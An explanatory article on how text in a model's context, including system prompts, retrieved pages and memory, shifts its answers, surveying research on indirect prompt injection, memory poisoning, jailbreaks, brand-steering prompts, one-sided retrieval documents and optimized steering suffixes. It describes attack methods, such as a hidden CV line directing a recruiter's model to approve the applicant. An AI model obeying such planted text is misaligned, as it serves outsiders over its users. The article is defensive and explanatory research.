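# How text in the context steers a language model's answers, and how to measure, trace and limit it

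## What it means to steer a model through its context

Large language models, such as those behind ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini, write by repeatedly predicting which piece of text comes next. Each prediction depends on the text before it, which is called the model's context. The context includes the user's question, but also much that the user did not write. The company deploying the model places a set of standing instructions, called the system prompt, before every conversation. The context may also include pages the software fetched from the web and notes about the user that the assistant saved from earlier conversations, known as memory.

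Steering a model through its context means changing its answers by changing the text in that context, without changing the model itself. Steering text is any text in the context that shifts answers in a consistent direction across many conversations. Someone may have put it there deliberately, or a company may have written a harmless-looking line into its system prompt without noticing the effect. Either way, the mix of answers people get to a question changes, even if no single answer looks wrong.

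### Writing one token at a time

Models work on tokens, which are words, pieces of words or punctuation marks, each with its own number. At every step the model takes the whole context and computes a probability for each token in its vocabulary. The software around the model picks one token, usually by a random draw weighted by those probabilities, adds it to the end of the context, and runs the model again on the longer text. Engineers call a model that works this way autoregressive. Course notes from Calvin University write out the probability of a four-word text as a product of such predictions, where the upright bar means "given":

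$$P(\text{tell, me, a, joke}) = P(\text{tell}) \times P(\text{me} \mid \text{tell}) \times P(\text{a} \mid \text{tell, me}) \times P(\text{joke} \mid \text{tell, me, a})$$

The same arithmetic holds for an answer to a question, except that the context now stands behind the bar in every factor. With $C$ for the context and $a_1, \dots, a_n$ for the tokens of the answer:

$$P(a_1, \dots, a_n \mid C) = \prod_{t=1}^{n} P(a_t \mid C, a_1, \dots, a_{t-1})$$

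A sentence at the start of the context can therefore affect the last token of the answer as well as the first. The formula also shows why early tokens matter so much, since each chosen token becomes part of the text that all later tokens depend on. A small change in the probability of one early token can determine what the whole answer is about. For example, if an answer about kettles opens by naming one brand, the sentences after it will mostly give reasons for buying that brand.

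### How the pieces become one sequence

Suppose a kitchen shop runs an assistant on its website, and a customer asks it for advice. Before the model writes anything, the shop's software assembles a context like this one, with an invented brand of kettle called Tarn:

| Part of the context | Who wrote it | Text |
|---|---|---|
| System prompt | The shop | You help customers of a kitchen shop. Be brief and friendly. |
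| Memory | The assistant, after an earlier conversation | The customer lives alone and dislikes noise. |
| Retrieved page | A reviewer unknown to the customer | After six months the Tarn is still the kettle we reach for every morning. |
| Question | The customer | Which kettle should I buy? |

The customer wrote 5 of these 37 words. In a real deployment, the customer's share is often far smaller, because system prompts can be pages long and a search may return several long documents.

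The table lists the four parts separately, but the model receives them as one sequence of tokens. OpenAI (2025) has published the format that its downloadable gpt-oss models use. Every message has one of five roles: system, developer, user, assistant or tool. What is usually called the system prompt goes into the developer message, and a fetched web page arrives as a tool message. Special tokens mark each message's beginning, end and role. The software joins all the messages into a single list of token numbers, ending with a marker that opens the assistant's reply, and the model continues from there. On the next turn, the finished reply goes back in as input, so an answer that steering text has tilted becomes part of the context for the next question.

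The format also sets an order of precedence for conflicting instructions: system messages come first, then developer messages, user messages and tool output. This order depends on the model's learned behaviour, so it is not guaranteed to hold. OpenAI similarly says that a developer message asking for a fixed output layout influences the model but does not guarantee that layout, and that a developer who needs a guarantee has to enforce it in the software that picks the tokens.

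David C explains why in *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, a December 2025 post for the UK's National Cyber Security Centre: inside the model there is no "data" and there are no "instructions", "there is only ever 'next token'". *ASIDE* (2025), which proposes a different design, locates the problem at the model's first layer. In that layer, an ordinary model turns each token into a list of numbers, its embedding, and a given word gets the same embedding whether it came from the shop or from a stranger's web page.

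The role markers do leave some trace deeper in the model, and Ye, Cui and Hadfield-Menell (2026) measured how much in *Prompt Injection as Role Confusion*. They wrapped identical passages of web text in the markers of each role and trained a simple classifier to identify the role from the model's internal activations. Since the passages were the same, the classifier could learn only the effect of the markers. They then relabelled the users' messages in 200 real conversations as tool output. On four models, the classifier still gave these messages a 76 to 88% probability of being user text and at most a 20% probability of being tool text, so wording that sounds like a user outweighed the label. The four models are of moderate size, from 20 to 120 billion parameters, so the exact figures may not carry over to the largest ones.

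### Probabilities and log odds

The review of the Tarn steers the shop's assistant if it changes how often the assistant recommends the Tarn. Measuring that change requires a baseline, which is the model's answers to the same questions without the text under test. If the assistant recommends the Tarn in 20% of conversations at baseline and in 25% with the review in its context, the shift is 5 percentage points, so one customer in twenty gets a different recommendation.

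Researchers often state the same shift in log odds. The odds of an answer are its probability divided by the probability of the alternative, and the log odds are the natural logarithm of that ratio:

$$L = \ln\frac{p}{1-p} \qquad\text{and, going back,}\qquad p = \frac{1}{1+e^{-L}}$$

At 20%, the odds of a Tarn recommendation are 0.20/0.80 = 0.25, and the log odds are −1.39. At 25%, the odds are 0.25/0.75 = 0.33, and the log odds are −1.10. The review has moved the answer by +0.29 in log odds, which multiplies the odds by four thirds. A probability of 50% has log odds of zero.

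Log odds are useful for comparing questions with different baselines. The same shift in log odds changes a probability near 0 or 1 by fewer percentage points than one near 50%. For example, a shift of +0.29 raises a probability from 50% to 57%, but from 98% only to 98.5%. Measuring shifts in log odds therefore makes it possible to average over many questions or compare one phrase with another. Percentage points remain the better unit for reporting how many people a steering text affects.

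### Text as instruction and text as evidence

The kettle review contains no request to the assistant, and a shop employee who read it would learn only that somebody likes the Tarn. It can still change the model's answer by acting as evidence, because a recommendation of the Tarn is more likely to follow a context that praises it. Text acts as an instruction when it contains a request, such as "Be brief and friendly", and the model carries it out because its developers trained it to follow instructions.

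Designers want outside material to serve only as evidence. Ye and colleagues write that tool outputs "should inform but not command". A system can at least try to keep instructions in that material from taking effect, but it cannot shut out the evidence in the same way, because a fetched page is supposed to change the answer.

In *Factual Yet One-Sided*, Yang, Dong and colleagues (2026) tested how far evidence alone can push a model's answers. They took 210 questions on 42 contested topics and built a searchable collection of documents. They added documents that argued only for the proposition to one copy of the collection, and documents that argued only against it to another. Claude Opus 4.8 answered each question from the five documents that the search ranked highest. A second model scored every answer as supporting (+1), neutral (0) or opposing (−1), and the stance score was the average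 over all questions.

When the added documents made up 6.4% of the debate material on a topic, the average score was +0.115 in the supporting copy and −0.129 in the opposing one. At 18.9%, the averages were +0.373 and −0.325. A score of +0.373 means that supporting answers outnumbered opposing ones by about 37 in every hundred. Only the added documents differed between the two copies, so those documents caused the gap of 0.70 between the scores at 18.9%. The percentages refer only to the debate documents on each topic, though. It would be much harder for an outsider to supply 18.9% of everything on the web about a well-covered subject.

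The same experiment compared the effects of instructions and evidence. At the two highest concentrations, Yang and colleagues kept the one-sided documents and added an instruction to weigh the strongest evidence from both sides equally. This moved the average closer to zero by between 0.019 and 0.130. When they instead left out the instruction and used two supporting documents, two opposing and one neutral, the average moved closer by between 0.186 and 0.287. Balancing the documents therefore had a larger effect than adding the instruction. They tested only one wording of the instruction, and another might have done better, but no wording can add the arguments missing from the context.

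Wu and Saxena (2025), in *Epistemic Bias Injection*, reach a similar result with a different method. They score how one-sided a passage is from its position in an embedding space, without human labels, and find that the slant of the retrieved passages correlates with the slant of the answer across 452 topics. They describe their slanted passages as factually correct, but one of their examples stretches that term. When asked whether the HPV vaccine is safe for adolescents, the steered model stresses that "some experts" worry about long-term side effects. Yang and colleagues give stronger evidence that their slanted documents are factual. Two people checked 252 of the 588 added documents, and after review all 252 were judged one-sided and supported by their sources.

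The line between instruction and evidence is not always clear. A page that calls the Tarn the right choice for anyone who dislikes noise contains no instruction, but it nearly determines the answer when the customer's stored preference is in the same context. Ye and colleagues also suggest, but have not tested, that a product page's enthusiasm might carry over into the model's tone and make the model more likely to recommend a purchase.

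### Prompt injection, direct and indirect

The vocabulary for steering a model through its context grew out of computer security, where people first worried about instructions. In September 2022 Riley Goodside posted examples in which he asked GPT-3, then OpenAI's main model, to translate a sentence into French. The sentence contained an instruction to skip the translation and print a joke phrase, and GPT-3 followed it even when the prompt included a warning that the text might contain such a trick. A day later, Willison (2022) named the problem in *Prompt injection attacks against GPT-3*. Developers were building products by appending a user's text to their own instructions, and he compared this to SQL injection, an old attack in which text typed into a web form runs as a command on the site's database.

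Programs that use databases can prevent this by sending the command and the user's text separately, so the database never treats the text as a command. Willison hoped for something similar for language models, with one slot for the instructions and another for the data. By April 2023 he had added a note that this looked extremely difficult, if not impossible, on current architectures. David C agrees and thinks there may never be a complete fix. He thinks the comparison with SQL has become dangerous because it leads experienced web developers to expect one.

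In Goodside's examples the user supplied the text, which is direct prompt injection. *Not what you've signed up for* (Greshake, Endres and colleagues, 2023) showed that an outsider can also supply it, by putting instructions in a web page or an email that a model reads while working for an unsuspecting user. The paper called this indirect prompt injection. For example, Bing Chat could read the open page from a sidebar in Microsoft's browser, and instructions on the page took effect even when the user couldn't see them. David C gives the everyday example of a job applicant who hides a line in a CV telling the recruiter's model to approve it.

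Greshake and colleagues worried about stolen data and self-spreading messages, but they also listed slanted summaries, suppressed sources and undisclosed advertising as threats. They noted that an injected text could copy itself into an assistant's memory and outlast the conversation. Microsoft has since found companies planting memories in assistants to promote themselves.

Context injection means placing any text in a model's context without the user's knowledge or consent. Indirect prompt injection, in which the text contains hidden instructions, is one form of it. If the maker of the Tarn had written the glowing review and arranged for the shop's assistant to retrieve it, that would also be context injection, even though the review contains no instructions.

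### How steering differs from a jailbreak

A jailbreak is a prompt by which a user gets a model to produce something it was trained to refuse, such as directions for making a drug. People often use the word interchangeably with prompt injection, and Willison (2024), in *Prompt injection and jailbreaking are not the same thing*, objected. In his definitions, which maxime.sh's *Prompt Injection versus Jailbreaking Definitions* reproduces, prompt injection needs a trusted text and an untrusted one joined together, while a jailbreak attacks the safety training inside the model. Systematic steering differs from a jailbreak in further ways:

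| | Systematic steering | Jailbreak |
|---|---|---|
| Who writes the text | A deployer, a website, a prompt seller or anyone else whose text reaches the context, with or without intent | The user |
| Who is affected | Everyone whose conversation includes the text | The user, and anyone the output then harms |
| Whether the user sees it | Usually not, or it looks ordinary | Yes |
| How long it lasts | As long as the text stays in the system prompt, the page or the memory | Usually one conversation |
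| What counts as success | A change, often small, in the rate of ordinary answers | One output that the model should have refused |

One edit to a system prompt can affect a very large number of people because it reaches every conversation, as happened with changes to the prompt of xAI's chatbot Grok in 2025.

The last row matters most for detecting the problem. In *LLM Whisperer*, Lin, Gerchanovsky and colleagues (2024) count an attack as successful if the model recommends a chosen brand or idea more often than at baseline while the prompts and answers still look normal to users. The brand need not become the most frequent recommendation. Dane Stuckey, OpenAI's head of information security, described the same kind of goal in a statement quoted in *Prompt injection* (Willison, 2025), saying that an attacker may want only to "bias the agent's opinion while shopping". By contrast, the standard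 jailbreak test that Ye and colleagues use, a set of 313 harmful requests, counts each answer as a success or a failure by itself.

A content filter also checks one text at a time, so it misses steering. The shop's assistant recommends the Tarn in 20% of conversations without the review and in 25% with it. The recommendations in both groups can be word for word the same, so nobody can tell from a single answer which group it came from, and the effect shows only in the rate. To have an 80% chance of detecting this increase at the usual 5% significance level, a tester needs about 1,100 answers with the review in the context and 1,100 without it.

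Filters on the incoming text also work poorly when that text acts as evidence. Fact-checking finds nothing wrong if the claims are true. Detectors for prompt injection look for planted commands, and Wu and Saxena point out that their slanted passages contain none. One of the usual quality scores for systems that answer from retrieved documents measures how faithfully an answer follows those documents. Yang and colleagues observe that an answer can therefore score well by faithfully repeating a one-sided set of documents.

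Lists of forbidden phrases have a weakness even against instructions, because there are endless ways to reword a command, as David C notes. They also skew surveys of how text is used to steer models. In *Indirect Prompt Injection in the Wild*, Khodayari, Acharya and Zhang (2026) searched 1.2 billion web addresses and two further sources for 3,963 telltale phrases and confirmed about 15,300 injections, 99% of which tried to override the model's task outright. A search for override phrases could hardly have found much else, and it would have missed any page that steers a model through selective but ordinary prose.

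Steering and jailbreaking overlap. In the same collection, 43% of the injections used the language of jailbreaks, although a website or one of its contributors had written them and about 70% sat in parts of the page that a browser does not display. Hidden text like this can be meant to elicit forbidden output in a conversation with a user who never asked for it. A deployer can do the same to all its users at once with a system prompt that makes the model less likely to refuse. Users can also be steered by prompts that they enter but did not write, such as those they copy from online libraries or accept from a chatbot's suggestions. The user can see every word of such a prompt, but Lin and colleagues found that replacing a few words with synonyms could raise the chance that the model mentions a chosen brand or idea by up to 78 percentage points.

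Ye and colleagues trace part of the overlap to a common cause, the attack text's resemblance to text from a more trusted source. In 1,000 attempts to make an agent send away a private file, they measured how closely the planted command resembled user text in the model's activations. The success rate was 2% where the resemblance was weakest and 70% where it was strongest. They found the same pattern in jailbreaks where the user's message imitates a more trusted source. Their explanation doesn't cover jailbreaks that don't impersonate anyone.

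## Why a short phrase changes answers on unrelated topics

A line in a system prompt can change a model's answers to questions on unrelated subjects. The most developed explanation is based on how language models learn to predict the next token in a very large collection of documents. Most of these documents keep the same author, genre or purpose throughout. A model predicts the tenth paragraph of a contract better if its predictions already reflect that the text is a contract. Training therefore favours models that pick up unstated features of a text, such as the kind of speaker or the task, and use them in every later prediction. Researchers call such a feature a latent concept.

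Suppose the kitchen shop's system prompt includes "better safe than sorry" in a sentence about hot pans. Cautious people probably use that expression more than others. If the model infers that the speaker is cautious, this can also affect what the assistant tells a customer about extended warranties or travel insurance, although the sentence is about neither.

### The answer as a weighted average

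Write $x$ for the context, $y$ for an answer and $c$ for a latent concept. The account then says:

$$p(y \mid x) = \sum_{c} p(y \mid c)\, p(c \mid x)$$

The factor $p(y \mid c)$ is the probability of the answer if the concept holds, and $p(c \mid x)$ is the probability of the concept given the context. The model's answer is an average over concepts, weighted by how well each one fits the text so far. Writing the question $q$ separately shows why a phrase reaches so far:

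$$p(y \mid q, x) = \sum_{c} p(y \mid q, c)\, p(c \mid x)$$

The weights $p(c \mid x)$ do not depend on the question, so a phrase that changes them enters the answer to every question. (Strictly, the question is also evidence about the concept, but it is the same evidence with and without the phrase.)

Bayes' rule gives the weights. In the form of odds, with $\bar{c}$ for the absence of the concept, it reads:

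$$\frac{p(c \mid x)}{p(\bar{c} \mid x)} = \frac{p(c)}{p(\bar{c})} \times \frac{p(x \mid c)}{p(x \mid \bar{c})}$$

The first ratio on the right contains the prior, the probability of the concept before the model read the text. The second ratio is how many times more likely the text is with the concept than without it.

*An Explanation of In-context Learning as Implicit Bayesian Inference* (Xie, Liang and colleagues, 2021) proposed this view to explain in-context learning, a model's ability to pick up a task from examples in its prompt without further training. Given the lines "Albert Einstein was German" and "Mahatma Gandhi was Indian", followed by "Marie Curie was", GPT-3 gives "Polish" the highest probability. Lists like this are rare in ordinary text, but biographies are common and often give a person's nationality after their name. Xie and colleagues argue that the model infers the concept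 the examples share, that a nationality follows a name, and continues accordingly.

They proved that this can work in a simplified setting. They assumed that each concept is a simple statistical generator of text (a hidden Markov model), that the language model has learned the mixture of these generators perfectly, and that the concept behind the prompt is one of them. On average, each example then lowers the probability of the wrong concepts relative to the right one by some factor. With enough examples, only the right concept keeps any significant probability, provided each example adds more information about it than the prompt's unnatural format removes.

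They also trained small models on about 10 million tokens of artificial text from five such concepts. Accuracy rose with the number and length of the examples. Learning from examples failed when the training text contained only one concept or when the prompt came from a concept absent from training. On this account, a phrase can only shift the model towards a kind of text it has already learned. Reordering the same four examples changed accuracy by 10 to 40 percentage points, which fits the theory less well because their order carried no information about the task.

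### One phrase, two phrases and a repeated phrase

Arithmetic with invented figures shows how a few words can matter so much. Suppose the model assigns a prior probability of 1% to the speaker being cautious, and a cautious speaker is 20 times as likely as anyone else to say "better safe than sorry". The system prompt contains that phrase and, later, a second expression that is also 20 times as likely to come from a cautious speaker. Customers ask whether they should buy an extended warranty. A cautious speaker says yes 90% of the time, and anyone else says yes 20% of the time.

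| Phrases in the context | Odds of a cautious speaker | Log odds | Probability of a cautious speaker | Share of yes answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.01 | −4.60 | 1% | 21% |
| One | 0.20 | −1.60 | 17% | 32% |
| Two, independent | 4.04 | +1.40 | 80% | 76% |

With one phrase, for example, the odds are 20 × 1/99 = 0.20, or a probability of 17%. The share of yes answers is then 0.17 × 0.9 + 0.83 × 0.2 = 0.32.

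Each phrase adds the same amount, ln 20 or about 3.0, to the log odds of the concept, but the first raises the share of yes answers by 11 percentage points and the second by 44. A tester who tried each phrase alone would find an 11-point rise both times and might expect 22 points from the pair, but together they produce 55. A third such phrase would add only 13 more points, because the share cannot rise above 90%, the rate at which a cautious speaker would answer yes.

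Multiplying by 20 a second time is valid only if the phrases are independent evidence, meaning that the second is 20 times likelier from a cautious speaker even in a text that already contains the first. A repeat of the first phrase doesn't meet this condition. A text that contains an expression once is fairly likely to contain it again whoever wrote it, because headings, templates and slogans are often repeated. If the chance of a repeat is 30% with a cautious speaker and 25% otherwise, the repeat multiplies the odds by only 1.2. The probability of a cautious speaker then rises from 17% to about 20%, and the share of yes answers from 32% to 34%. The second half of a familiar saying also adds little, since it usually follows the first.

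Bayes' rule requires this discount, but a real model may not apply it. Finding out whether repeating a line in a system prompt strengthens its effect therefore requires measurement.

### From a handful of examples to a different persona

In *Belief Dynamics Reveal the Dual Nature of In-Context Learning and Activation Steering*, Bigelow, Wurgaft and colleagues (2026) turned the account into a formula with parameters they could fit to real models. They used five sets of 1,000 yes/no questions, each built around one persona: psychopathy, Machiavellianism, narcissism, moral nihilism, and the belief that life has no meaning. Each question asks whether the model would say a given statement. In each set, "yes" fits the persona for half of the statements and "no" fits it for the other half, so a general tendency to agree could not be mistaken for the persona.

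The researchers filled the context with up to 128 of these questions, each answered as the persona would. They then asked another question from the same set and recorded the probability of the persona's answer. For each number of examples, they averaged this probability over 100 random selections.

Their model has only two concepts, the persona and its absence. The log odds of the persona start at a value $b$, which reflects the prior. If every example supplied the same amount of independent evidence, $N$ examples would add an amount proportional to $N$. Earlier experiments had found that successive examples add less and less, so Bigelow and colleagues used a power of $N$ instead:

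$$L = b + \gamma N^{1-\alpha} + a\,m, \qquad p(\text{persona's answer}) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-L}}$$

Here $\gamma$ is the strength of the evidence, and $\alpha$, between 0 and 1, is how quickly the returns diminish. The last term is the effect of a steering vector, which they also tested as a way of changing the answers. The vector is added to the model's internal activations with strength $m$ and shifts the log odds by the same amount whatever the examples are.

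The formula produces an S-shaped curve. With invented values of a 1% prior ($b = -4.6$), $\gamma = 1$, $\alpha = 0.5$ and no steering vector, the probability of the persona's answer rises from 1% without examples to 7% with 4, 35% with 16, 80% with 36 and 97% with 64. A test that stopped at four examples would therefore show only a small increase. The flat top of the curve would also fit the finding that five turns of conversation history can have a similar effect to fifty.

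The persona's answer becomes the likelier one where $L$ passes zero, which gives a crossover point:

$$N^* = \left[-\frac{a\,m + b}{\gamma}\right]^{1/(1-\alpha)}$$

With the invented values, the crossover comes at about 21 examples.

Bigelow and colleagues fitted the four numbers $a$, $b$, $\gamma$ and $\alpha$ separately for each model and each set of questions. They left out a few neighbouring steering strengths at a time, fitted the formula to the rest, and predicted the probabilities at the strengths they had left out. For Llama-3.1-8B, the correlation between predicted and observed values averaged 0.98 across the five personas for the probabilities and was 0.97 for the crossover points. The crossover correlation was equally high for Gemma-2-9B and lower, at 0.91, for Qwen-2.5-7B. These three open models are small, with 7 to 9 billion parameters. In an appendix, the researchers repeated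 the main test on a Llama model with 70 billion parameters and again found a correlation of 0.98. That model began to match the persona after only a few examples.

The agreement is close, but the test was easier than the correlation suggests. It held out only steering strengths, so the formula had already been fitted to every persona and number of examples it predicted, without being tested on a new persona. The formula also describes averages over many contexts, and Bigelow and colleagues note that it fits these better than the raw data. For someone investigating a system prompt, the main limitation is that the contexts contained whole series of answered questions, and the test question came from the same questionnaire. The experiment shows an inferred persona spreading only between statements that express it, so it does not establish that a single phrase about pans can change advice about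 insurance.

### What obedience does not predict

In the persona experiment, the answers changed even though the contexts contained no request to adopt a persona. The simpler explanation, that models obey instructions, therefore covers many cases of steering but not all. The one-sided documents that Yang and colleagues added to a search collection also changed answers and contained no instructions, though they were about the same questions the model had to answer.

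The latent-concept account makes more specific predictions, none of which follow from obedience to instructions. A phrase should shift the answer to a question only if people who fit the concept would answer it differently from others. For example, a hint that the speaker is cautious should affect advice on warranties but not the answer to a question about the capital of France. The pattern of shifts across many questions should therefore point to the concept behind them. The account also predicts that two weak hints can have a large effect together, as in the table above, and that the effect stops growing once the concept is nearly certain.

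*Harmful Content Is Not Enough* (2026) tests another case, where harmful answers on a narrow subject in the context lead a model to give harmful answers on other subjects. The effect spread to unseen questions when the prompt presented the harmful answers as behaviour to continue, but harmful content alone was not enough to cause it when the prompt presented the answers as evidence to consult. This result held across several prompt templates and independent draws of content, though the size of the effect depended on the model, the content and which part of the conversation's structure the messages appeared to come from.

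This finding fits a version of the account in which the concept that matters is the kind of speaker whose text the model is continuing, and it is hard to explain if only the words matter. The same earlier answers are evidence about the assistant when they appear in its own voice, but about someone else when they appear in a document it consults. However, the experiment doesn't cleanly separate this explanation from obedience, because a prompt that presents answers as behaviour to continue comes close to asking the model for similar answers.

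The account can also explain why a model follows instructions. An instruction is evidence for a concept such as "a text in which the assistant does as it is told", and the model then continues that kind of text. That flexibility makes the account harder to refute, so the informative experiments test for results it rules out, such as a shift in answers to questions to which the concept is irrelevant.

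### Who chooses the concepts

Nobody observes a latent concept directly in these experiments. Xie and colleagues built their concepts into the training text. Bigelow and colleagues chose theirs by choosing the questionnaires, and they assumed that the probability of the persona's answer equals the probability of the persona. An investigator with a suspicious system prompt has no predefined concepts to test. If a phrase makes an assistant recommend more insurance, anyone can propose a cautious speaker as the cause, but they could have explained a different shift by proposing a different speaker. The explanation becomes more convincing only if the investigator names the concept first and then predicts the shift on untried questions.

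The sum over concepts is also an assumption. *In-Context Learning Dynamics with Random Binary Sequences* (2023), an earlier paper led by Bigelow, suggests that a model might instead select the most probable concept and answer from that one alone. In the warranty example, the share of yes answers would then stay at 20% after one phrase, because a cautious speaker, at 17%, is still the less probable option. The second phrase would raise the share straight to 90%. Smooth average curves cannot rule this out, because an average can rise gradually even if each context switches abruptly, as long as the switches happen at different points. The persona experiment averaged over 100 contexts at every step.

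### Are models really Bayesian?

Falck, Wang and Holmes (2024) challenge the Bayesian account in *Is In-Context Learning in Large Language Models Bayesian?*. They tested the martingale property, a condition that any Bayesian learner must meet on data whose order doesn't matter. Suppose a model has seen 50 flips of a coin and predicts the next one. If it instead invents some further flips before making its prediction, the prediction should stay the same when averaged over many such runs, because the invented flips contain no new information.

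Falck and colleagues ran such tests on models from Llama-2-7B to GPT-4. When the models generated 25 flips, most models stayed within the range expected of a Bayesian learner, with GPT-4 as the main exception. Failures became more frequent when they generated 100. In a similar experiment with bell-curve data, every model tested except GPT-3.5 clearly failed. Falck and colleagues conclude that in-context learning is not Bayesian. They used simple artificial data, so the size of the failures in ordinary conversation remains unknown. These failures could still matter for steering, because a model's replies become part of its context. If a model treats its own replies as new evidence, a shift measured on the first question may grow or fade as the conversation continues.

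In *LLMs are Bayesian in Expectation, Not Realization*, Chlon, Khamis and colleagues (2025) accept that such failures rule out exact Bayesian prediction, and measure how much accuracy the models lose as a result. After 256 observations of a two-symbol sequence, the predictions of two Qwen2.5 models were worse than exact Bayesian predictions by only 0.020 and 0.011 bits per symbol. For comparison, a fair coin flip carries one bit. On simple tasks, a model can therefore break the rules of Bayesian inference and still predict almost as well as if it followed them.

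A good fit doesn't show that a model computes anything like Bayes' rule, though. In *Bayesian scaling laws for in-context learning*, Arora, Jurafsky and colleagues (2024) fitted a Bayesian curve to seven models with 1 to 405 billion parameters and compared it with three curves that have no Bayesian basis. The average errors ranged from 0.160 to 0.168, and the Bayesian curve's was 0.163. The researchers say they have not proved that models are Bayesian. The same caution applies to the 0.98 correlation in the persona experiment. Bayes' rule alone would make evidence grow in proportion to the number of examples, $N$, but Bigelow and colleagues used a power of $N$ taken from earlier measurements.

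The Bayesian curve can be useful even as a description. Arora and colleagues used it to compare Llama 3.1 8B before and after training to follow instructions. The training had lowered the prior probability of unsafe behaviours, but enough examples in the context still brought them out. In the persona formula, this kind of training lowers the starting point $b$, but the model still responds to evidence.

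The link between inferring a concept and acting on it is also weaker than the formula assumes. *BayesBench* (Samanta, Magesh and colleagues, 2026) gave seven open models evidence one piece at a time. Larger models were better at inferring hidden features, such as which of four types a film viewer belonged to, but did not reliably predict the viewer's next rating better. In a coin-flip task, the larger models often overreacted to the evidence, while the smaller ones often underreacted. When the models judged accounts of personal disputes, the writer's style affected the tone of the replies, even where it might barely change the verdict. For example, people who conceded fault received more reassurance. A tester who looks only at verdicts or recommendations could therefore miss an effect on tone.

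Newer models can apply Bayes' rule well when the prompt sets out the problem. Filbry, Melo and Gal (2026), in *From Prompts to Posteriors*, gave models a list of invented protein classes, their prior probabilities, the rules linking them to measurements, and the measurements themselves. Models that answered without reasoning first departed far from Bayes' rule within a few measurements. With reasoning mode on, the newer open models came close to the exact result on the simpler version of the task. But the prompt asked for the probabilities outright, whereas steering depends on inferences that nobody requests, so a model that does well on this task may still give a stray phrase far too much weight.

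Without special training, a model may infer almost nothing useful about some hidden features, such as a user's preferences. In *Bayesian Fine-tuning Yields Language Models that are as Bayesian as their Beliefs Allow*, Tsvilodub, Waldis and colleagues (2026) studied models that recommend one of three flights after seeing which flights a user chose before. Unmodified Gemma-2 9B agreed with an ideal Bayesian adviser about as often as random picks would. After training on that adviser's recommendations, it agreed 84% of the time, compared with 69% after training on the users' true preferences instead. Because even close agreement doesn't show how the model reaches its choice, the researchers also searched its internal activations. They could read estimates of the user's preferences from the middle layers of both trained versions, but found no comparable signal in the unmodified model.

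## What happens inside the network when a phrase takes effect

The latent-concept formula predicts how a phrase changes a model's answers, but it doesn't describe the computation in the network that produces the change. Researchers study that computation by recording the numbers inside a model while it runs and overwriting some of them to see whether the answer changes.

### From the phrase to the next token

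Nearly all large language models are transformers, a kind of neural network made of stacked layers. Llama-3.1-8B, for example, has 32. At each token's position the network keeps a vector, a list of up to several thousand numbers, which starts out as the token's embedding. Every layer adds something to this vector, so it works as a running total. Engineers call it the residual stream. Zhu and Zhu (2026), in *One Token Can Be Enough*, write one layer as two additions, with $h_i$ for the running vector at position $i$:

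$$\tilde h_i = h_i + \text{Attn}(h_1, \dots, h_i), \qquad h_i^{\text{next}} = \tilde h_i + \text{MLP}(\tilde h_i)$$

The MLP is a small network that processes each position separately. Only attention moves information between positions, so a phrase can affect a later token only through attention. Each layer has many attention heads, and each head multiplies the running vectors by learned matrices to get a query $q$ for the current position, and a key $k_j$ and a value $v_j$ for every position $j$ up to and including it. The head's output is a weighted average of the values:

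$$o = \sum_j w_j v_j, \qquad w_j = \frac{e^{\,q \cdot k_j/\sqrt{d}}}{\sum_m e^{\,q \cdot k_m/\sqrt{d}}}$$

Here $d$ is the length of the keys. The weights add up to one, and a position gets a large weight if its key matches the query. As the model begins its answer about a warranty, a head might give a weight of 0.05 to "sorry" in the kitchen shop's "better safe than sorry". Then 5% of the head's output comes from that token's value. By the middle layers, this value also includes information from the rest of the phrase, which earlier layers have mixed in.

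Each token can attend only to itself and earlier tokens, so the vectors at the phrase's tokens don't depend on the question that follows. The phrase's keys and values are therefore exactly the same in every conversation with the same system prompt, and only the weight that later positions give them varies.

After the last layer, the model compares the running vector $h$ at the final position with an output vector $u_t$ for each token $t$ in its vocabulary. The probability of a token is proportional to $e^{u_t \cdot h}$. For two possible answers, this gives:

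$$\ln\frac{p(\text{yes})}{p(\text{no})} = (u_{\text{yes}} - u_{\text{no}}) \cdot h$$

If the phrase changes the final vector from $h$ to $h + \delta$, the log odds shift by $(u_{\text{yes}} - u_{\text{no}}) \cdot \delta$, whatever $h$ was. A phrase that added the same $\delta$ after every question would therefore shift every yes/no answer by the same amount in log odds. Real phrases only approximate this, since the attention weights change with the question. (The formula also leaves out a rescaling of the vector just before the comparison.)

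### Directions that stand for a behaviour

If a phrase works by adding something to the running vectors, a steering vector like those in the persona experiment should be able to add it directly. The usual recipe for computing one takes examples that show a behaviour and matching examples that do not, records the running vector at a chosen layer and position, and subtracts one average from the other:

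$$v = \bar h_{\text{with}} - \bar h_{\text{without}}, \qquad h \leftarrow h + \alpha v$$

The subtraction removes what both sets have in common, such as grammar, and $\alpha$ sets the vector's strength. Hadley and Gultepe (2026) used a variant in *Subliminal Learning is Non-Semantic Distillation*. They asked a model to talk about each of 55 animals in turn, then subtracted the average of all 55 vectors from each one.

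Zhu and Zhu explain why a change to an existing token can stand in for added text. Let the last token of a prompt have the unnormalised attention weight $a$ and the value $v$, and let an extra token have the weight $a'$ and the value $v'$. The head's output stays the same if the last token alone takes on the combined weight and the averaged value:

$$a_{\text{new}} = a + a', \qquad v_{\text{new}} = \frac{a\,v + a'v'}{a + a'}$$

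They prove that adding one vector to the last token's running vector can make both changes at once, if some direction alters the token's attention weight but not its value. The proof covers a single layer and holds everything else fixed. A vector built for one later position also fits positions whose queries differ from that position's query only in certain directions. For other positions, the error grows as their queries get farther from that set. The match is generally harder to preserve when the extra text has several tokens.

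Many methods add the steering vector at every token the model writes. In tests across four models and five tasks, adding it only over a short span starting at the last token of the prompt, and sometimes at that token alone, often kept much of the effect. Later positions still attend to the altered vectors, and the first words of the reply become context for the rest. A phrase at the start of a context can have a lasting effect in the same way.

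### A suffix that imitates a steering vector

In a bachelor's thesis at ETH Zurich, *Creating Steering Vectors via Input Optimisation*, Akar (2026) tested exchanging text for vectors and vectors for text. Akar first computed a vector for answering in German from pairs of German and English texts. When this vector was added to Gemma-2-2B, a small Google model, at the tokens between an English prompt and the reply, the model answered 90% of 30 prompts in German.

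A program then searched for text with the same internal effect as the vector. It started from 20 meaningless tokens at the end of the prompt and replaced them one at a time, keeping replacements that brought the activations at four layers closer to those the vector had produced. The search did not reward German output. When each prompt had its own suffix, four small models answered in German 87 to 100% of the time.

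Akar also searched for a single suffix that would work on 20 prompts at once, and tried it on new prompts and other models:

| Model used in the search | German answers to 30 new prompts | German answers from other models to the original 20 prompts |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma-2-2B | 73% | Gemma-1.1-2B 65%, Gemma-2-9B 5% |
| Qwen3-1.7B | 80% | Qwen2.5-1.5B 95%, Qwen3-4B 60% |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 97% | Llama-3.2-1B 95% |

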